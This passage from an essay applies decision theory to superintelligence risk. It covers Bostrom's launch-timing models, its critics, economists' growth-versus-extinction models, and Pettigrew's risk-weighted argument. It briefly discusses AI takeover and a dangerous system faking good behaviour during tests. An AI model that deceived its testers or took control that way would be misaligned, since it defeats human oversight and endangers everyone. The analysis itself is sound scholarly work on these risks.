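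A single bet could even be the safer choice if it ended a series of others. Suppose other dangers have a 1% chance of destroying civilisation each year. Civilisation then has about a 37% chance of surviving a century, and a single bet with even odds that permanently removed those dangers would raise that chance to 50%. If the yearly risk were 0.1%, civilisation would have about a 90% chance without the bet and should refuse it.

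The first case resembles the roulette player's, since taking one large risk is better than taking many small ones. But the roulette player has no other way to get her $200, whereas a civilisation facing a 1% risk each year can also try to reduce that risk, for example by making nuclear war less likely. If it halved the yearly risk, its chance of surviving the century would be about 61%, and the single bet would no longer be the safer choice.

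## Launching superintelligence when everyone now alive will die anyway

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people alive today might reasonably accept a high risk from superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. If they refuse the risk, their civilization may survive for many centuries, but they will all still die. His argument surprised many readers because he was best known for warning about human extinction.

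In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, she can expect to live only a few more months, although her risk of dying on any one day is small. The operation might kill her at once, but if it succeeds she gains many healthy years. Bostrom rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play can expect to go on living. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared human aims could cure their diseases and reverse aging.

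He considers only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. In his calculations, extinction is therefore bad only because it kills those people. He left the impersonal view, which also considers future generations, for later work.

### Forty years or fourteen hundred

In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. He puts the average remaining life without it at 40 years, since world life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy people of about that age in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. Someone who faced that risk forever would live for about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

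If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. More generally, write m0 for the hazard rate (the yearly probability of dying) without superintelligence and m1 for the rate after a successful launch. The average remaining lifetimes are then 1/m0 and 1/m1. If q0 and q1 measure the quality of life before and after, launching gives people more life, adjusted for quality, when

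x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

The limit depends heavily on how much people would gain from success. If success added only 20 years, so that people lived for 60 more years instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. If those 60 years were also twice as good, the limit would be two thirds.

Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the online forum LessWrong, where he told one reader that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading. The paper's simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and it leaves out much else that matters.

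The bad default supports a launch because 40 years is a low average to beat, not because people like variance. With a 50% risk, launching gives people an average of 700 more years, and almost anyone would prefer a certain 700 years to 40. The wide spread of outcomes counts against the launch. As Bostrom notes, few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, although it leaves their average unchanged. For someone who values life at the square root of its length, like the patient considering surgery in an earlier example, the limit on acceptable risk falls from 97% to 83%. If success adds only 20 years, it falls from 33% to 18%.

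### How long to wait

A patient can sometimes postpone an operation until surgeons have a safer method, though she may die in the meantime. Superintelligence might also become safer if researchers have more time. Suppose a launch today would kill everyone with probability p, and that research lowers p at a rate k a year. Waiting a short time, dt years, has three effects on a person's life expectancy.

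1. The risk falls by k × p × dt. A successful launch is worth 1/m1 years, so this adds k × p × dt/m1.
2. The person can count on living through the interval even if the launch then fails, which adds dt.
3. The person has a probability m0 × dt of dying before the launch, and would lose the (1 − p)/m1 years that it offered on average.

Waiting therefore pays as long as

k × p/m1 + 1 > m0 × (1 − p)/m1

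Multiplying both sides by m1 and collecting the terms in p gives

p > (m0 − m1)/(k + m0)

People should wait until the risk has fallen to the level on the right, then launch. The starting risk affects how long the wait is, but not that level. If the risk starts at p0 and has to fall to p*, the wait is ln(p0/p*)/k years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

With k at 10% a year, the launch level is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19%, and a risk that starts at 50% takes 9.5 years to fall that far. Bostrom derives the same formula in his Appendix A by finding the launch date that maximizes life expectancy. By 10% progress he means that the risk ends each year 10% lower than it began, which is a continuous rate of about 10.5%, so his launch level is 18.6% and the wait is 9.4 years. Waiting that long raises average life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, even though about a fifth of people die before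 the launch.

The table gives the launch level and the best wait for different rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

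These figures match Bostrom's table except for the 31 years, which he printed as 14.3, a mistake noticed by a reader on LessWrong. The waits are longest when progress is slow, because fast progress soon makes a launch safe enough, and without any progress waiting doesn't make it safer.

The formula probably makes waiting look worse than it is, because it assumes people die at a constant 2.5% a year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year, since most people die in old age. At that rate, the launch level for 10% progress would be about 6%, and the wait from a 50% risk about 20 years. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow older, so the best wait in this model is probably between 9 and 20 years.

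### What changes the answer

Many people care less about their distant future. If they discount each later year by 3%, 40 more years are worth about 18 years today, and 1,400 more are worth about 33. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching then falls from 97% to 44%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grows from 9.4 years to 11.3. Living longer than 1,400 years would add little value, because even an endless life would be worth only a little over 33 years. Bostrom partly accepts the objection that 1,400 is an arbitrary number. Discounting weakens that objection, but it also means that the 97% figure depends on caring about one's distant future almost as much as about next year.

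The better life would be after a successful launch, the sooner people should launch. If life becomes twice as good, the best wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7, and if it becomes ten times as good, to 4.1. However good life became, people should still wait about 3.6 years in this case, because waiting improves their chance of reaching it. When life improves, a higher discount rate can also shorten the wait instead of lengthening it. With life twice as good, someone who discounts at 5% should wait 5.7 years, and someone who discounts at 1.5% should wait 7.7, because the more impatient person wants the better life sooner.

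Bostrom also allows that extra years may matter less to people who already have many. He values life at its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power 0.74. This concave curve lengthens the 6.7-year wait to 8.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 21%. He took the exponent from research in health economics, where lives last decades instead of centuries. A much more cautious curve, such as Bernoulli's logarithmic one, would change the conclusion by making any risk of immediate death unacceptable, just as the Kelly rule, taken literally, allows no risk of extinction.

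The best launch date also differs between people. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, and future years are not discounted, someone who can expect ten more years should accept a launch after four months, when the risk is about 48%. Someone who can expect 60 more years should wait almost 13 years, until the risk is about 13%. People who are poor or unhappy also have less to lose. Bostrom concludes that a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off, should generally favor an earlier launch.

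Bostrom considers an opposing view that living to about seventy matters a great deal and living longer matters little, which would give young people more to lose from a failed launch and less to gain from a successful one. He rejects this view because he thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly when people are ill, lonely or in pain. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

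### Hurry first, then pause

Bostrom expects progress on safety to be fastest just after developers have built a system they could deploy, because researchers can then test the real system and use it in their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, then 25% a year for one year, 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. A risk of 50% would fall to about 35% after the first stage and 26% after the second.

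The best pause often ends exactly when one of these stages does, so its length depends largely on a timetable that Bostrom assumed. If the system already exists and progress in the third stage is 5% a year, the best pause is 3.6 months when the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years when it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years when it is 80%.

If the early part of a pause is so productive, it can make sense to reach the pause sooner. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose that developers are ten years from being able to build superintelligence, that an immediate launch would have a 50% risk, and that research lowers that risk by 5% a year until the system exists. The table applies Bostrom's formulas with 3% discounting, life twice as good after success and his concave curve. It assumes, as he does, that developers could in principle skip the ten years entirely. The last column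 gives the number of certain years, discounted and at today's quality, that people would value as much as each option.

| Strategy | Launch | Risk at launch | Worth as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build it at once, then pause | After 1.3 years | 26% | 42 years |
| Build it in ten years, then pause | After 11.3 years | 16% | 37 years |
| Build it in ten years, no pause | After 10 years | 30% | 32 years |
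| Build it at once, no pause | Immediately | 50% | 26 years |

Hurrying is the best of these strategies if developers pause afterwards and the worst if they don't. Bostrom suggests that the leading developer could pause until its rivals catch up, but adds that any lead is currently a few months. A lead that short might cover the first stage, but a pause of 1.3 years would probably need an agreement between rivals. The calculation also assumes that researchers would learn as much from a system built in a rush as from one they had ten years to prepare for.

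Bostrom also warns that a pause could move development into military programs or less cooperative countries, let computing power build up so that later progress is more sudden, or turn into a permanent ban. He does not think his models alone support any particular policy.

In another model, developers don't know how dangerous the system is and learn from tests. They launch earlier after good results and later after bad ones. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch by about 14 months and lowers the risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the launch forward by about two years and raises the risk by 1.5 percentage points. Testing raises expected utility by roughly 3% to 4% in both scenarios. Bostrom assumes that the chance of failing a test equals the chance that the system would cause a catastrophe, so the results would not hold for a dangerous system that could fake good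 behavior.

### The people left out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls speeding up AI development reckless and holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to study only the interests of people alive today. Much of Bostrom's earlier work emphasized the vast number of people who might live in the future. Häggström fears that Bostrom can now defend the paper as a calculation of what one moral view implies, while policymakers take it as advice to hurry. Jan Kulveit raised a similar worry on LessWrong, and Bostrom agreed that people might well quote the paper that way.

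Bostrom replied to Kulveit that he does not endorse the person-affecting view overall. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it helps to study the parts separately. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, answered that the view is too implausible to be worth studying separately. He argued that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have risked everything for remote chances of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago.

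Bostrom thinks governments act more like they are trying to help current citizens than like they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. He points out that they spend far more on current services than on preventing climate change. Habryka accepts that people care less about future generations, but says this is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out. He thinks almost any politician would consider it a catastrophe if everyone alive became infertile, even if they all went on to lead happy lives.

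Even modest concern for future generations makes the wait before launch much longer. One reader recalculated Bostrom's basic model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make a launch safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch drops from about 19% to about 6%, and people still expect to live for about 1,000 years. The selfish reasons for hurrying are weak here because delaying the launch by up to a decade changes life expectancy little. If people would give up half their life expectancy, the wait is at least 28 years in every case the reader considered.

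The same reader compared a launch that has a 97% chance of killing everyone with one that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest very long lives. Bostrom's simple model treats these as equally good because the average lifespan is the same. The reader thought most people would find the second launch horrifying, and that the first is even worse for anyone who cares about humanity's survival. Bostrom replied that going out and killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that the second launch would also produce extremely unequal lifespans, which some people regard as bad in itself. These are good reasons to distinguish the two cases, but they also show that life expectancy alone cannot determine whether a launch is acceptable.

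### Whose operation is it?

Unlike heart surgery, which a patient can refuse, launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who wanted to wait. Häggström objects that Bostrom never discusses consent. Häggström admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

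He also doubts that people would agree. He thinks most would be baffled if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom measures the length and quality of life, but people may also care about their descendants, or about living in a world they understand. Bostrom does argue that concern for children and grandchildren favors a later launch, that concern for parents and grandparents favors an earlier one, and that the two may roughly cancel out. This argument does not cover concern for descendants who are not yet born.

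When Kulveit objected that the paper put a social planner in the patient's place, Bostrom replied that a cost-benefit analysis can inform a decision without settling who should make it. He expects the real decision to come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, and he wants to help people influence it for the better. This is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but it gives no one the right to act on the result. The person with ten years left would launch at a 48% risk, more than three times what the person with 60 years left should accept, so no single launch date can suit them both.

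### Other ways to live longer

The simple model assumes that people would live 40 more years without superintelligence, but medicine might extend their lives anyway. If people alive today had a 10% chance of living another 1,400 years through other research, their average remaining life without superintelligence would be 176 years, and the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to 87%. If the chance were 50%, the limit would be 49%.

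Bostrom considers this possibility in his models of pauses. In the scenario above with a 50% risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if other medicine has already cut the death rate to one in 1,400 a year. With a risk of 80%, it grows from 6.3 years to 18, or to 34 if people discount the future at 1.5% instead of 3%. Even before such treatments exist, Bostrom says, it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that aging would slow by 90% within five years. But as one reader complained, he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his conclusion considerably.

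Other readers suggested cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, but very few people use them. He would also welcome progress in longevity medicine. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and gives this as a further reason to delay any pause until late in development. Another reader saw the same hope as a reason not to build superintelligence yet, since less powerful AI might provide many of the benefits with less danger. Bostrom's strongest reply is that waiting has dangers besides aging, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which could kill much of the present population even if humanity later recovered.

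### What success would have to bring

In the models, everyone shares the benefits of a successful launch. One LessWrong reader asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires could afford the treatments. Average life expectancy would rise by only about four hours, which would justify almost no risk. If a tenth of the population lived for 1,400 years and everyone else for 40, the average would be 176 years, and by Bostrom's formula any risk below 77% would be worth taking. But nine people in ten would face that risk without gaining any extra years.

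The models also treat immediate death as the worst possible result. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests, might not kill everyone, so the highest tolerable chance of misalignment could be above 97%. But survival could be worse than death. A reader, cousin_it, worried that powerful people might align superintelligence only with themselves and use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

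By ignoring such outcomes, Bostrom assumes a limit on the decision-maker's losses that may not exist. Suppose a launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone and a small chance of an outcome ten times as bad as success is good. In the simple model, launching would beat 40 years of ordinary life only if the chance of that outcome were below about 4%. cousin_it thinks such outcomes are typical when an attempt to align superintelligence narrowly fails, but does not estimate their probability.

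## How much extinction risk to accept for faster growth

Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk depends on a bad default, in which everyone now alive will die. Economists have studied a better default, in which humanity survives and people keep their present standard of living or slowly get richer. Taking the risk then offers faster growth, and the value of that growth depends mainly on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer.

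### Running a dangerous machine

The economist Charles Jones treats advanced AI as a machine that society can switch on and off. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published the following year, supposes that consumption per person grows at a rate g while the machine runs, and that each year of use has a probability δ of ending humanity. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT) and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). The survivors then keep their new standard of living forever. A planner chooses T to maximize

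e^(−δT) × u(c)

where u(c) is the yearly value of living with consumption c, and being dead has a value of 0.

Another year of use brings more consumption but risks everything people already have. Write u′(c) for the value of one extra unit of consumption. The planner should keep the machine running as long as

δ × v(c) < g, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a typical American's year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v starts at about 6. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the machine should run until v reaches 10.

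On a logarithmic curve, v rises by one whenever the logarithm of consumption rises by one. For v to rise from 6 to 10, consumption must therefore grow 55-fold (e^4), which takes 40 years of use. The chance of surviving those 40 years is 67%, so this planner accepts a 33% risk of extinction.

Jones compares this with more concave curves, using γ to measure risk aversion, as Weitzman used η. The logarithmic curve has γ = 1. When γ is above 1, the curve is bounded, meaning it approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. The last column of the table gives the largest one-time risk that a planner would accept in return for unlimited consumption under Jones's curves.

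| γ | Years of use | Increase in consumption | Extinction risk accepted | Most risk accepted for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | any below 100% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 8% |

With γ = 2, life today has a value of 6, and even infinite wealth could raise that only to 7. A gain of 1 can't justify more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction, which would lose the existing 6.

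These planners all dislike variance, because their utility curves are concave. They run the machine because it raises expected value, sometimes only slightly. The logarithmic planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to raise expected value from 6 to 6.7. A planner who valued every dollar equally would never switch the machine off, because average consumption would keep growing by about 9% a year while the chance of survival fell toward zero.

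The 33% also depends heavily on δ. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, the loss from the first year of use (0.02 × 6 = 0.12) is larger than the gain (0.10), and no planner in the table should switch the machine on. Jones says he made up both values of δ, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish between them.

People with different incomes would also disagree about how long to run the machine. With γ = 2 and δ = 1%, someone on half the average consumption would want to run it for more than 11 years, at a risk of about 11%, while someone on twice the average would not want to run it at all. Everyone is staking a life, and the poor have more to gain from growth. Bernoulli's poorer player was more cautious than his richer one, but he was staking money.

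### When growth saves lives

When utility is bounded, extra consumption is worth almost nothing to the rich, but they can still benefit from living longer. In lecture slides, Jones (2025) reports that a planner with γ = 2 or 3 would accept a one-time extinction risk of 2% or less for faster growth alone. If AI also halved death rates, even a planner with γ = 3 would accept a risk of about 25%.

Suppose people have a 1% chance of dying each year and the planner discounts each later year by 1%. A person can then expect 1/0.02, or 50, discounted years of life. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67, which would justify an extinction risk of up to 25% even if consumption never changes. As in Bostrom's model, both the gain and the possible loss are years of life.

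This calculation counts a death from cancer and a death from AI as equally bad. But after extinction there would be no births to replace the dead, as there are when people die of cancer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) gives this as a reason why humanity should be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk death. It cites an evolutionary argument that a danger shared by all members of a lineage is worse for the lineage than an equal danger that each member faces separately, as with the plants that shared the same weather.

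Society can also pay to make AI safer. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per person. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified if the risk is spread over two decades. In most versions of the model, spending at least 1% is justified even if people place no value on future generations. In an earlier draft, Jones compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

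Jones adds that the right amount to spend depends on how well the spending works. If it removed only a tenth of the 1% risk, it would be worth $10,000 a person, or about half a percent of GDP a year for two decades.

### A default that keeps growing

In Jones's simple model, consumption stays flat if nobody uses the machine. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner instead assume that consumption keeps growing at 1.75% a year, close to the historical rate. This weakens the case for gambling when utility is bounded, because ordinary growth also brings utility close to its ceiling, but more slowly.

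They consider an AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. It might never arrive, or it might arrive without taking over society's main decisions. If it does take over, it might be misaligned from the start, or have good goals at first but fail to correct them as circumstances change. Write p₁ for the probability that it arrives, p₂ for the probability that it then takes over, p₃ for misalignment and p₄ for the later failure. The overall chance of catastrophe is

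p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

which is about 19% if each probability is one half. The failures they describe include an AI that cares nothing for people, one that provides some of what people need but leaves out something essential such as fresh water, and one that stops working after people have forgotten how to live without it.

Growiec and Prettner argue that only an AI takeover would allow growth of 20% or 30% a year, because human decisions would otherwise slow everything down. The planner therefore can't have the fastest growth without the risk of extinction. Their main comparison omits a middle course in which people keep control of a very capable AI and the economy grows somewhat faster than before. Including it would improve the default outcome and make the gamble less attractive.

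The table gives their results for growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%. The third column repeats the calculation with a year of life worth six years of consumption, as Jones assumed.

| Risk aversion | Immediate extinction risk accepted | The same, with Jones's value of life | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | any below 100% | any below 100% | 20 years after takeover |
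| 1 | 45% | 59% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% | 379 years |

A planner with logarithmic utility (a risk aversion of 1) would accept the certain extinction of humanity in 42 years in return for growth of 30% a year until then. At a risk aversion of 0.7, the value of consumption grows faster than the planner discounts it, so a future of fast growth without extinction is infinitely valuable and any chance of it is worth taking. Growiec and Prettner prefer a risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic, and conclude that a planner should almost never accept an AI that promises faster growth unless it is nearly certain to be safe.

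That conclusion is weaker than the second column suggests. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be worth nothing. With a risk aversion of 1.5, people already have 99.5% of the highest possible value, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner vary growth, discounting and risk aversion, but not this ratio of 47,000. With Jones's value of life, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to 16%. More cautious planners still accept less, but the model doesn't establish that the limit is below 1%.

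The acceptable risk also depends on whose curve the planner uses. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders or company heads will make the real decision, and suspect that these people are much less averse to existential risk than most. If a leader has a logarithmic curve and the public's is more concave, the leader could accept a risk many times higher than the public would, even if they agree about every probability.

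Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much a planner would pay to make the AI completely safe. With a logarithmic curve, removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. At 30% growth, consumption multiplies by eight in about seven years, so the planner would in effect be accepting a seven-year delay. Removing a 1% immediate risk and a 1% risk of extinction fifty years later is worth about 25% of consumption a year. These figures support spending much more on safety than the world does now, but they don't justify any particular budget, because nobody knows how to make AI completely safe.

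### Risks that build up and risks that come once

The danger from Jones's machine builds up with use. A yearly risk of 1% adds up to 18% over 20 years and 33% over 40, so switching the machine off early avoids part of it. If the danger comes entirely at launch, survivors have no reason to stop, and the way to reduce the danger is to prepare better beforehand.

People may face both at once, if they already live with a yearly risk of extinction, from nuclear war for example, and a launch could end it. Binder's model deals with this case. Write m for the yearly risk from other causes and r for the risk that a launch would kill everyone. Research lowers r at a rate k a year, and a successful launch removes all danger permanently. People should wait while safer technology adds more to humanity's chance of survival than other dangers take away, which means as long as

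r > m/(k + m)

If the risk from launching falls by 10% a year (k) and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of killing everyone each year (m), they should launch once the launch risk falls to about 1%. If it starts at 20%, that takes about 30 years, during which the other dangers add up to a 3% risk of extinction. Waiting still raises humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 96%.

Bostrom's similar rule allows a launch at a 19% risk because it uses each person's chance of dying, whereas Binder's uses humanity's chance of extinction. Decision-makers who care mainly about their own survival would accept a risk between these two. For example, a government that puts its own chance of being destroyed at 1% a year would launch at a risk of about 9%.

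Binder warns that sharing a safety technique could therefore increase the danger, by making a launch safe enough for such a government but not for humanity. In the model as it stands, the government would launch anyway once the risk fell to 9%, so the warning holds only under a further condition, such as a threat that will soon pass. Suppose a war scare lasts one year. The government would wait if a launch had a 12% risk, but would launch if a new technique cut the risk to 8%.

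A takeover could also replace a one-time risk with one that keeps growing. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI whose side effects become more dangerous as consumption rises. If the yearly chance of extinction starts at zero and rises by 0.03 percentage points each year, humanity can expect to last about 72 years. Their baseline planner never accepts this risk. Jones's planner can switch the AI off after 4.5 years and keep the gains, but Growiec and Prettner expect a takeover to be irreversible.

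### Growing out of danger

Faster growth can reduce the total risk of extinction. Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face serious dangers but too poor to spend enough on preventing them. Suppose this period lasts until incomes have quadrupled, and the risk of extinction is 0.5% a year until then. With growth of 2% a year, the period lasts 69 years and the total risk is 29%. With growth of 4%, it lasts 35 years and the total risk is 16%.

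In the example, the danger depends on how long people stay in the middle range of incomes. If the danger came from each new technology instead, faster growth would bring the same number of dangerous inventions in less time, so the total risk would not fall. It could rise if people had less time to make each invention safe.

Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell model how a richer society might escape. As Growiec and Prettner describe the first version, the yearly risk of extinction is proportional to

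C^ε × H^(−β)

where C is consumption, H is the amount of "safety goods", and ε and β measure how strongly each affects the risk. Growth raises the risk at first. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and their lives more, so they put more of their resources into safety and the risk eventually falls. Jones's planner switches off the machine for the same reason.

To have a chance of surviving forever, a society must keep lowering its yearly risk of extinction. A constant risk of 0.1% a year makes extinction certain eventually, but if the risk starts at 0.1% and halves every 50 years, the total chance of extinction is only about 7%. In a 2025 version of the model, Aschenbrenner and Trammell show that survival requires the share of output used for consumption to fall toward zero fast enough, so that society eventually spends almost everything on safety.

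Rival countries might fail to agree on such spending, since each would like the others to pay. Growiec and Prettner add that people have to stay in charge or hand control to an AI that can correct its goals. An AI with fixed goals that ignored the danger would spend nothing on safety, and growth would then make extinction certain. The argument supports faster growth that people can steer, but not a rush toward just any technology that speeds growth up.

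### If extinction is not the worst outcome

The growth models give extinction a value of zero and every other outcome a positive value, so extinction is the worst outcome and a cautious planner tries to avoid it. But if some futures are worse than extinction, survival has the wider range of outcomes, and a cautious planner could accept more extinction risk.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew used this possibility to challenge longtermism, the view that improving humanity's long-run future should be a top priority. He considered four futures and measured their value in years of extremely happy human life. The last column applies Lara Buchak's risk weights with r(p) = p^1.5. Someone this cautious would trade a 50% chance of 100 for a guaranteed 36.

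| Future | Value | Probability | Weight for the cautious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so preventing extinction has a high expected value. With the cautious weights, the miserable future counts almost five times as much as the happy one, and humanity's prospects are worse than extinction. Preventing extinction makes both long futures more likely in the same proportion, so the cautious person should oppose it. On this reasoning, a charity that worked for a peaceful end to humanity would be a better cause than one that worked to prevent extinction.

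Pettigrew extends the conclusion to people who aren't cautious. He imagines a climber leading seven others on the same rope. Five of the eight would accept the risk of a serious fall to reach the summit and three would not. He thinks the leader should turn back, because someone who chooses for others should give extra weight to the most cautious. Critics reply that a utilitarian, who cares only about total well-being, has no reason in principle to adopt other people's attitudes to risk.

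Pettigrew doesn't recommend acting on the argument, and says he isn't sure what follows from it. The numbers certainly aren't very reliable. If the chance of the miserable future were below about one in 24 million, instead of one in ten million, the same cautious person would favor preventing extinction. One critic doubted that such a future could be as likely as Pettigrew assumed. The result also reverses if the happy future is about three times as good as the miserable one is bad, perhaps because art and knowledge have value beyond the pleasure they bring. In that case, it would still hold for someone sufficiently more cautious.

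Other critics take the conclusion as evidence against Buchak's theory, since almost anyone would think it mad to destroy the world to avoid a one-in-ten-million chance of misery. Pettigrew answers that expected utility theory has strange results too, since it can favor raising the chance of a billion-year future by one in 100 trillion over saving a million lives today.

A more practical reply is to try to prevent the miserable future directly. Pettigrew finds that at moderate levels of caution, working for survival quickly becomes the better choice if the same effort also makes good futures more likely than bad ones. His argument is therefore a better reason to worry about how good the future will be than to give up on survival.

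### Compared with what?

A cautious altruist also has to decide what to be cautious about. The Worldview Investigations Team (WIT) at the research organization Rethink Priorities distinguishes caution about how good the world will be from caution about the difference one makes compared with doing nothing.

Suppose a donor can give to a malaria charity with a 50% chance of saving some lives, or to a project with a one-in-100-million chance of preventing a global catastrophe. If she is cautious about how well the world turns out, she has an extra reason to choose the project, because it guards against the worst outcome. If she is instead cautious about how much difference she makes, she should choose the malaria charity, because the project will almost certainly achieve nothing. The distinction doesn't matter if she maximizes the average outcome, because subtracting the same default from every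 option doesn't change their order.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves and colleagues object that caution about the difference one makes can lead a person to choose a plainly worse prospect for the world. In this version of their example, a fair coin toss determines how good the world will be.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| She does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 22 |

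Suppose that without a donor's help, the world will be worth 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Option A adds 10 either way, so the world ends up worth 20 on heads and 10 on tails. Option B adds nothing on heads and 22 on tails, so the world ends up worth 10 or 22. A donor who cares only about how good the world is should prefer B, since it offers equal chances of 10 and 22 rather than 10 and 20. But if she values the difference she makes at its square root, she will choose A.

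One defense of judging an action by the difference it makes is that people usually know more about the effects of their actions than about the total value of the universe, so this may be a sensible rule of thumb. Another is that causing an improvement may matter in itself. WIT gives the example of a philanthropist who moves millions of dollars from helping malnourished children to helping farmed insects that she thinks have a 1% chance of being conscious. Many people would complain that she has almost certainly wasted the money, even if the average benefit is higher.

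The first defense has a serious weakness, because the best choice can depend on the default. In another of WIT's examples, a gambler needs $1,000 by tomorrow. If she has $950, she should look for a safe way to make $50, but if she has $100, she should try a long shot. If she judged each bet only by what it adds or takes away, she would make the same choice in both cases. Anyone who judges bets this way has to reject the idea that a bad default can justify a gamble.

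Being cautious about the difference one makes also requires choosing a default to measure that difference against. Suppose an action would prevent a storm if a coin lands heads and cause an equally bad one if it lands tails. The chance of a storm is the same either way, but a person who is cautious about the difference she makes will refuse to act because she dislikes the even chance of making things worse. Almost any large project could have such side effects, so this caution tends to favor inaction. If she already gives to a charity every month, doing nothing means continuing to give, so the same caution discourages her from stopping.

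An AI company could exploit this freedom. Suppose it expects a rival to launch a system with a 20% risk of extinction, and could launch its own first with a 15% risk. Its launch would lower the risk by five percentage points compared with the rival's launch, but raise it by almost 15 points compared with an agreement that neither will launch. To judge by total outcomes, the company would have to compare all three futures and estimate how likely the agreement is.

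## AI safety plans made in the belief that catastrophe is likely

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist about superintelligence, advises against most of the long shots people suggest to him, even though he expects almost any launch of superintelligence to end in disaster. People who expect this seem to have the same reason to take long shots as a hockey coach whose team is a goal behind.

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a post on 1 April 2022 that is usually called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem of making advanced AI safe, or even try very hard. He suggested that people instead help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he measured by humanity's log odds of survival. The title, which presented this as MIRI's new strategy, was partly an April Fools' joke, but the security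 researcher Jeffrey Ladish writes in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that he had heard Yudkowsky make almost all the same points on other days.

In *AGI Ruin*, also from 2022, Yudkowsky explained why he expected failure. People usually solve hard problems by failing and trying again, and he thought they could solve this one with a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he argued that the first failure with a powerful enough AI would kill everyone. Tests on weaker systems only partly substitute for retries, because some faults may first appear in powerful ones. One developer's caution wouldn't remove the danger either, because Yudkowsky expected five others to be able to destroy the world within two years of the leader gaining that ability.

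### The success curve

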